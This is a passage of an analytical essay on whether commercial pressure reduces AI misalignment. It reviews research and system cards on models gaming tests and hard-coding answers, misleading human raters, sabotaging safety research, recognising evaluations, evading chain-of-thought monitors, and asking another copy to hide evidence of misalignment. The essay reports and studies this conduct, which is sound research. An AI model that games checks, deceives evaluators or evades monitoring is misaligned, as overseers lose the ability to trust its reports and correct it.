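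Company earnings are an even less specific signal. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on earnings stayed at 37%, according to ITPro. The two figures cover different groups, and managers reported both about their own companies. Still, large firms are expanding their use of agents without a matching rise in reported profits. A firm could not tell from disappointing profits whether the model made mistakes, the staff used it badly or a rival cut its prices, so profits give the developer little guidance on what to fix.

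The premise that buyers see incompetence therefore holds only under some conditions. Developers often correct incompetence when someone can check the output with reasonable effort and a fix is known. Coding agents meet these conditions when good tests exist, but unreviewed code and most advice do not.

People other than buyers can also check for capability failures. When the BBC repeated its test of news answers, the share with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37%, although general improvements in the models may explain the change. In a five-month trial, Full Fact recorded 39 major chatbot errors, then asked the same questions again after publishing its fact checks. Some chatbots gave corrected answers, often citing its articles, while others repeated the error. A charity and public broadcasters did this checking, so some capability failures also need outside effort, contrary to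 the claim that only misalignment does.

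## Can misalignment stay hidden from customers and developers?

Unlike an error in a chatbot's arithmetic that survives because nobody checks it, misalignment can survive even when people do check. Developers train models on the results of those checks, so a model may learn to pass them without doing the work.

### How training rewards the wrong thing

Developers refine most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can teach a chatbot to sound confident whether or not it is right. Confirming that an answer is correct can take experts with plenty of time, so developers rely on people who spend a few minutes on each answer, miss subtle errors and tend to approve of confident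 answers. Collecting ratings for every answer would cost too much, so developers train a separate program, the reward model, to predict them, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters favour confident answers, so will the reward model.

A simplified calculation, with illustrative numbers, shows when training favours cheating. Suppose a pass earns one point and honest work passes with probability h. A cheat passes unless the checker recognises it, which happens with probability p, and the developer deducts k points for a recognised cheat. Honest work then earns h on average and cheating earns (1 − p) − pk, so training favours cheating when

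p < (1 − h) / (1 + k)

Suppose a model earns one point for passing a task and can pass honestly 30% of the time. If there is no deduction for caught cheating, cheating earns more on average than honest work unless the checker catches at least 70% of cheats. A one-point deduction lowers that threshold to 35%, but it deters only the kinds of cheating that the checker catches often enough. If the checker catches half of the attempts to edit the tests and a tenth of some subtler cheat, editing the tests earns nothing on average, while the subtler cheat earns 0.8 points and honest work earns 0.3. Harder tasks make cheating more attractive because the model succeeds honestly less often.

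Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training has this effect on human judges. They trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. Their 45 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements. After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, but its correctness barely improved. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become careless.

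When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models were correct more often and misled people far less often when they were wrong. At least some of the skill the models lacked was therefore within reach, and the usual reward did not develop it, so the original result was not purely a capability failure. The study used small models and hurried judges, so the effect may be smaller when professionals review the work of current systems. Wen and colleagues warn, however, that developers who check a few examples by hand can be misled in the same way.

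Developers now also train models heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming and mathematics. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models, where the second model in each pair was the first with more of this training. In every pair, the second model exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring 32% to 170% more often. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on others. This fits the idea that the training caused the increase, because much of it consisted of coding problems.

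One of their settings shows how a customer could miss such behaviour. The model is an email assistant that decides which messages its user should read, and one message recommends replacing the model with a better assistant. The researchers measured how much more often a model told the user to ignore this message than a similar one about a different product. A customer whose assistant did this would not know the message existed.

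### When cheating looks like skill

Cheating can also make a product look better than it is. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks the model exploited flaws in the test environment to learn about hidden tests or find the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon three ways, treating the runs with cheating differently each time.

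| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believed GPT-5.6 was not significantly ahead of its best competitors.

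METR could produce the lowest figure because it looked for cheating. A firm that accepts work whenever the tests pass counts a successful cheat as a success, so its own records would resemble the last row of the table. The firm might even prefer this model to a rival that doesn't cheat. Models may cheat at a different rate in an ordinary workplace than in a test environment with exploitable flaws, and METR cautions that the wording of its instructions can affect how much they cheat. But a firm that relies on its own automatic tests is also vulnerable to this kind of cheating.

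*SpecBench* starts from the observation that agents now write more code than any developer can review, which leaves tests as the main form of oversight. In one of its experiments, an agent asked to build a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) produced 2,900 lines that did little more than look up memorised test inputs. Someone judging by the program's length and test results would have thought it a substantial piece of work.

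Models sometimes cheat even though they can tell that the user would object. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case where OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program but instead found the answer that the scoring system had already calculated. When o3 was asked ten times whether such a plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On another task, instructions not to cheat had almost no effect, and o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts even when the task described research with real consequences. But on some other tasks, o3 consistently judged that its cheating was what the user wanted, so not every case was clearly misalignment.

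METR thought this cheating was fairly harmless because the programs usually failed in obvious ways and the model often described its method openly. METR also said that developers have some incentive to stop reward hacking, since it hurts users and therefore profits. Several developers still had the problem, which suggested to METR that it was hard to solve.

In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models exploited flaws in anywhere from 0% of attempts (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). A model that scores zero may have stopped cheating, or may have stopped only the kinds of cheating the benchmark can detect. In 2025, METR warned that penalising detected cheating could teach models to cheat in ways that are harder to detect, and preferred that developers repair the flawed test. If blatant cheating disappeared, METR said, it would have to check more carefully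 whether the problem was gone.

### What ordinary safety training repairs

Training that teaches a model to cheat on tests may also teach it other things. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They started with a model trained only to predict text and told it about ways to cheat, through extra training documents or instructions. They then trained it on coding exercises from Anthropic's own training process, choosing ones they knew were open to cheating.

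The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the exercises had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users in test scenarios, reasoned about harmful goals and sometimes pretended to share its developer's aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for research into detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

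Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training, using RLHF with prompts that resembled chatbot conversations. The model behaved well in conversational tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A customer who only chatted with it, or a developer who tested it only in conversations, would have found nothing wrong.

Three remedies worked: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises. With the third remedy, the model still cheated but mostly did not go on to the other misbehaviour. The researchers did not think the misaligned models were dangerous, partly because their misbehaviour was still easy to find. The failure was therefore hidden only from people with a narrow set of tests, and a developer who tested more widely could find and fix it.

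### What auditors can find

How much investigators can see depends on their access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue an objective and then asked four teams to work out what it was. The model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things its training had never rewarded. For example, some of its training documents claimed that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong.

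Each team had three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the training data, looked for revealing patterns inside the model and tried prompts that might expose the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference, since the fourth may have been less skilled or less lucky. But the fourth team's access was the most like a customer's, and a customer usually has less time and no reason to suspect a hidden objective.

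Independent testers can see more than customers do, but in two METR assessments, developers decided who got this access and had some influence over what the public learned. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited written reasoning, which customers do not normally see, in return for the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. The companies could not veto this report, but any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. METR also admits that the need to preserve working relationships affected which redactions it challenged.

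### Models that recognise a test

Even close inspection may mislead if a model recognizes that it is being tested, because this *evaluation awareness* can change how it behaves. Unlike Volkswagen's emissions-test software, a language model can learn to recognize tests in training without anyone intending it.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly in a test. Across 26 sets of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers varied whether the models recognised a test and found that recognising one made them take fewer covert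 actions. They could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. If it did, the improvement would be smaller in customers' use than in the tests.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of alignment and often understood their precise purpose. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple detectors trained on the internal activity of six models distinguished test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. Given one prompt of each kind, the best detector for each model would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the models act on the difference.

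### Reading a model's reasoning

Apollo's and METR's results both depended on current models writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. When that reasoning mentions a plan to cheat or a suspicion of being tested, a person or another program can catch it. Researchers call the ease of doing this *monitorability*.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating reassuring, because a developer able to detect and report such behaviour would probably also detect something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. It gave some credit to OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's reasoning, since such training could have taught the model to conceal its intentions. METR said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get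 another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than three months later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The overview also acknowledges that Astra's monitorability had decreased. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without OpenAI's monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them in sabotage tasks. The fuller model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

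Fewer flags and less informative reasoning together are close to what METR had warned about. If the monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, a model that writes less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved the same way. There is also evidence that the improvement is real. Astra did better in tests of whether it respected security boundaries and stayed within its authorised scope, which depend at least partly on what a model does. Most of the troubling results came from tests in which Astra was instructed to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages in the model's reasoning, and thought the risk might largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment other than reading the chain of thought.

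### Is detection just an engineering problem?

Most of this evidence comes from constructed settings. Marks and colleagues planted the objective, MacDiarmid and colleagues taught their model about cheating, and OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade its monitors. These experiments show what can happen and which methods can detect it, but they don't measure how often customers receive a misaligned product.

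Experiments that deliberately train a model to misbehave are often criticised for exaggerating the danger, but they can also make detection look easier than it is. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested a detection method that had been almost perfect on one such model. It did little better than guessing on their own model, whose misleading behaviour had arisen from standard training. This is a single comparison, but it is a reason not to assume that auditors who can find a planted objective would find one that arose by accident.

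In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception but call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and that better AI also improves detection. If detection fails, other safeguards, such as secure computer systems and financial controls, can limit the damage. They expect companies to test a system on unimportant work before trusting it with important work. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would immediately shut it down and have it redesigned.

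A trial period removes systems that misbehave where people can see them, as the robot does, but a coding agent that recognises its tests can pass a long trial. The argument about examining a model's workings is stronger, and the auditing game supports it, since all three teams that could look inside the model and its training data succeeded. But this is mainly an advantage for developers, because customers cannot inspect the weights of most commercial models and have to trust that the developer did. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say the value of this advantage depends on how a company designs its system and how much it invests in understanding it.

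Those are partly commercial decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used looped Transformers, a more efficient design that passes information through the same parts of a network several times. This can let more of the computation happen without appearing in the written reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. He warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Customers notice when a model is faster or cheaper, but most never see its unedited reasoning, so few would be likely to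 reward a company for keeping that reasoning readable if doing so made the model slower.

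## Does misalignment grow as models become more capable?

The argument's fourth premise is that misalignment may get worse as systems become more capable. "Worse" can mean that misaligned acts become more frequent, more harmful or harder to detect, and a model can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another.

To find out whether misaligned acts are becoming more frequent, researchers have to give successive models the same tasks and count the misbehaviour. Total misbehaviour can rise even if the rate falls, because people give better models more work. A model that cheats on 1% of 1,000 jobs cheats ten times, while a successor that cheats on 0.5% of 10,000 jobs cheats fifty times.

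The harm from a misaligned act depends on the model's skill and what its users let it do. An agent that deletes the wrong files does more damage on a company's servers than on one laptop, even if it is no more likely to delete them there. Evidence about harm comes from tests of the most a model can do and from real accidents.

Detection is harder to measure because researchers can't count the misbehavior they miss. They get around this by creating cases in which they know the model is misbehaving, for example by telling it to misbehave, and counting how many their monitors catch.

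Together, these trends can make a falling flag rate misleading. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 2% of tasks and its developer's monitors catch 90% of those cases. Its successor misbehaves in 1% of tasks, but the monitors catch only 60%. The share of tasks flagged falls from 1.8% to 0.6%, while the share with uncaught misbehaviour doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. GPT-6 Astra's lower flag rate could fit this pattern, but without the catch rate in ordinary work, nobody can tell whether the uncaught share rose or fell.

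### The right skills and the wrong goal

The clearest early experiments on misalignment in capable systems used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by rewarding them for reaching a goal, then changed the setting. They use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent earns little reward in the new setting because it still acts skilfully but appears to pursue a different goal.

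In one game, CoinRun, the agent has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right. In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and chests outnumbered keys two to one. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned no reward.

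A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that a simple score can easily hide this failure. An agent trained in the usual way still got the coin in 59% of levels where the coin could be elsewhere, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Someone who only counted coins might think the agent was moderately competent and needed more practice.

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some other goal must usually coincide with the intended one during training but not afterwards. An agent without robust skills fails by acting incompetently instead. They argue that a wrong goal might be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad results. This is a reason to expect misaligned acts to do more harm as systems improve, but it does not show that they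 become more common. The CoinRun experiments do not test this, because they varied the training levels and not the agent's general ability.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. But this fix requires the developer to know which two things coincide in training. In a game, the coincidence is obvious once someone thinks to move the coin, whereas a commercial model's training data contains an enormous number of such coincidences.

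### Which safety scores rise with capability?

If a safety problem shrinks as models become more capable, companies that compete on capability will reduce it without trying to. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested which safety problems shrink this way. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and put the tests on a common scale. A model's capability score is its value on the weighted combination of the 12 results that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

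Next they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They reversed the scores on some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

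| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It does not repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists tricks that people wrote to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
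| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It does not echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks rose strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers may do better to work on problems that persist as models grow. The result can also depend on the measure. Two common measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 95.5% and 20.1% with accuracy, because the first also gives credit for correct answers.

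The benchmarks at the top of the table matter less to the argument about markets than they seem to. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize what is right, but OpenAI's o3 planned to cheat despite recognizing that this went against the user's wishes. MT-Bench rewards answers that people like, so a high score cannot rule out the persuasive errors that Wen and colleagues found. Both benchmarks measure something close to what customers can see and would pay for.

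Most of the benchmarks at the bottom of the table don't measure misalignment either. Knowledge useful for weapons is a capability, and the jailbreak tests are about users who want to cause harm. Only MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy measure something like a model failing to behave better when it has the skill to. More capable models scored worse on both, although MACHIAVELLI scores differed little between models. Two benchmarks are not much evidence, and with 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 39% in either direction could easily be due to chance.

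The models also date from 2024 or earlier, before developers relied so heavily on training with tasks that a computer can mark. Newer results suggest that this training matters more than capability itself. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models exploited flaws more after such training, and in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated more than Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model.

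### Wrong goals or no consistent goal?

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain could be of a more worrying kind. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by behaving erratically. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

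Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its squared error is 9. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9 and its average squared error is also 9. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. Their main analysis uses a version of this formula for probabilities.

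Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. In every setting, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

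Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

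Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced systems will often resemble industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. That would help buyers, because they can detect erratic mistakes by running a task several times and comparing the results. This check misses consistent mistakes. In one experiment, averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. The method is of little use when an agent's actions are irreversible, such as sending a payment.

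RobertM, writing on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, objects to the paper's definition of incoherence in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A model that almost never errs could score close to 1 for incoherence if its few errors were random, though it would not be incoherent in the ordinary sense. RobertM also writes that consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments, apologising for sloppy wording in the accompanying blog post but defending the paper on the grounds that errors became less consistent with greater intelligence in two of three settings. Those two were the imitation task and a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, organisations and well-known humans by their own impressions. Results were mixed in the third setting, which used real language models,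 and the revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues calls the relationship "inconsistent".

Other critics question the finding about longer reasoning, which the researchers consider their most robust. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible, whichever model is reasoning, so the effect might come from the questions. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* attributes most of the inconsistency to models losing track of earlier instructions during long tasks, some to models failing to look for information they need, and the least to models that understand the situation but choose wrongly. As a test, it proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision to see whether the model corrects itself. On the definitions used here, the first two are capability failures.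 Users of coding agents often run into the first, so developers have a commercial reason to work on it.

The measure also works poorly for misalignment that occurs only some of the time. The Anthropic model that MacDiarmid and colleagues taught to cheat tried to sabotage safety research in 12% of attempts. If each attempt scores 1 for sabotage and 0 for honest work, and the target is 0, the error is 0.12, the squared bias is 0.12², or 0.0144, and the variance is 0.1056. Error-incoherence is therefore 88%. By this measure the model looks erratic, although each act of sabotage may have been deliberate and well planned. The author who replied to RobertM acknowledged that the paper did not study whether errors within a single attempt fit together.

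Hägele and colleagues also qualify their conclusion. They divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. They believe the second kind was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. They worry that it would come to dominate when developers train on a poor objective, because greater capability shrinks the other errors. Developers who train on hurried human ratings or flawed tests have this problem. The paper is therefore some evidence against the idea that models develop wrong goals by themselves, but Hägele and colleagues point out that it makes reward hacking relatively more important.

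### What developers report about their own models

With most major releases, developers publish a *system card*, a document that describes how they tested the model. Anthropic's cards and risk reports are the most useful series because the company repeatedly gives an overall judgement of the danger from misalignment. The table lists each judgement beside what Anthropic said about the model's behaviour.

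| Model | Behaviour in tests | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Misaligned behaviour about as rare as in Opus 4.5, with some increases | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Better than earlier models on nearly every safety measure | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | No new concerning alignment properties | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
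| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Best score so far on Anthropic's broadest alignment test | Low |

The behaviour improved, but the rating worsened from "very low" to "low". The change came before Opus 5.5, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, attributes it to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. In July, Anadolu Agency had reported Anthropic's admission that its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

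Anthropic therefore lowered its rating for reasons other than a measured increase in misbehaviour. On several measures, misbehaviour became rarer. *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an outside summary, gives the rate of destructive actions as 0.8% for Mythos Preview, down from 25% two generations earlier. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reports that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it is given. Customers notice and hate these faults, which may partly explain the improvement.

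Cheating on tests has been harder to reduce. AllThings.How, a technology site, reports from the Opus 4.7 card that the model tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, the same rate as Opus 4.6. When the instructions told the models not to cheat, the rate was 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. The newer model therefore cheated less only for customers who told it not to.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, attributes the diverging columns to capabilities improving faster than alignment techniques. A more capable model can do more damage in the rare cases when it misbehaves, so the overall danger can rise even as misbehavior becomes rarer. The series fits this explanation but cannot confirm it, because the judgements are verbal rather than numerical and their scope has changed. The rating for Opus 4.6 covered Anthropic's narrower category of sabotage, meaning autonomous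 actions by the model that contribute significantly to later catastrophes.

Anthropic also changed its tests for Opus 5.5, adding longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. The changes probably improve the tests, but scores from different cards are comparable only if Anthropic ran the older models on the new scenarios too. Ren and colleagues warn that companies can present gains in capability as gains in safety by choosing benchmarks whose scores rise with both. They cite a bias test that Google DeepMind reported as a safety measure, although its scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

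Companies also evaluate their own models, and a worse result can lose them customers. Anthropic's willingness to publish one counts in its favour. Still, a critic on LessWrong argues in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* that some of the card's reassuring conclusions depend on evaluations that the card's own findings put in doubt. The critic praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, and does not claim that the model is unsafe.

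Outside review of the August report was limited. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future. In the August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case earlier models would give little warning.

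## When has commercial pressure reduced misalignment?

Optimists about the market argue that a misaligned system is a bad product. A company that cannot rely on an agent to follow its instructions will not give it important work, so a developer that wants the sale has to fix the agent first. On this view, developers will do most of the alignment work that outsiders fear will be neglected, because it is profitable.

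### Why a system might have to be safe to sell

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human jobs will consist of controlling AI systems, including specifying what a system should do and monitoring whether it does it. They expect market forces to drive most of this change, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". They prefer audits, strict limits on what a system can reach, and automatic shut-offs to having a person approve every decision. In their view, that person usually ends up approving decisions without checking them, or the firm loses to a competitor with a less safe method. The controls they prefer limit the damage whether a system lacks skill or has the wrong aim, so they could give a firm some protection against misalignment even if it can't recognise the problem.

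They allow for exceptions. For example, if a careless company's agent ran almost every consumer device and destroyed data on all of them, the company's eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, a 2019 interview, Shah gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry most about the long-term future. He expected systems to fail in small ways before they failed catastrophically, and he expected developers to fix the underlying problem instead of patching the symptom and redeploying. His example was fairness, where evidence of biased systems led to a great deal of research. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. He knew that others disagreed with him about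 whether developers would fix the underlying problem.

Just after OpenAI released GPT-4, Haydn Belfield, who studies AI policy, argued in *If your AI model is going to sell* (2023) that the model's most remarkable gains were in safety and gave OpenAI a competitive advantage. OpenAI had spent six months on this safety work, and reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. Neither figure measures misalignment very directly, since the first concerns users' harmful requests and the second depends partly on knowledge.

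Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in the same month that companies racing to build the most powerful systems should invest heavily in alignment out of self-interest. Society cares about safety, he wrote, and nobody would let a company deploy a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity. He expected a reaction like the one to Covid, when governments went from apparent indifference to lockdowns within weeks. Even a clumsy reaction could stop a release if the developer could not show that its system was safe. But Aschenbrenner did not think companies were already doing enough, and he was trying to persuade them to change. He thought existing methods would fail once people could no longer judge a model's work. His argument relies on journalists, employees and governments as well as customers, so only part of it concerns commercial pressure in the sense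 used here.

A critic replied, much as Christiano had replied to Critch, that commerce rewards systems that only appear to do what users want. The critic expected companies to spend enough to prevent embarrassing chatbots, but thought the same methods might not work on more powerful models. Companies that had solved the problems blocking sales might then wrongly conclude that their systems were safe.

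One writer on AI safety divides "alignment by default" into three claims and gives each a rough credence: ordinary training techniques are enough (15%); if not, ordinary market incentives are enough (30%); and if those fail too, familiar government tools such as liability and safety standards are enough (20%). The remaining 35% covers cases that need something more unusual. The figures add up to 100%, so they seem to be separate shares of all cases. If so, market incentives would be enough in about 35% of the cases that ordinary techniques leave unsolved (30/85). A reader asked why customers' preferences should add so much when developers already have a strong reason not to build something that kills them.

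### Faults that customers noticed

GPT-3 is the oldest and strongest example of commercial pressure reducing misalignment. When OpenAI began selling access to it in 2020, the model had learned to continue text. If a user asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it could return a list of similar requests, because such a list was a plausible continuation. The model could write simple explanations, but it did not treat the user's words as an instruction. It was therefore misaligned by the definition used here, and customers could see the fault immediately.

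In January 2022 OpenAI made models refined with human ratings the default for its customers. People who compared answers preferred those from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A model less than a hundredth of the size could therefore be more useful because it was trained to do what people asked. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that alignment training can do much to prevent deliberate misuse, call alignment instrumental in the commercial deployment of language models. OpenAI had to pay the raters and took about 19 months to change the default, but it didn't need a regulator to tell it that customers wanted a model that followed instructions.

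The market pushed developers to fix a model that ignored requests, but the same method also produced a fault that customers could not see. Wen and colleagues found that training models on human ratings made people accept more wrong answers. The critic's distinction between pleasing users and serving them applies here.

Microsoft quickly reduced misbehavior by its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, without changing the model's tendencies. In February 2023, early users found that it could become hostile or declare its love for them in long conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. Within days of the first reports, Microsoft capped the number of turns, which prevented most of the embarrassing conversations.

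Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, sometimes passed coding tests by writing the expected answers into the program or changing the tests. Anthropic noticed this before release, partly corrected it, and described it in the system card. Customers then complained that the model cheated. In May, Anthropic said that its next models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, took such shortcuts 65% less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks prone to them.

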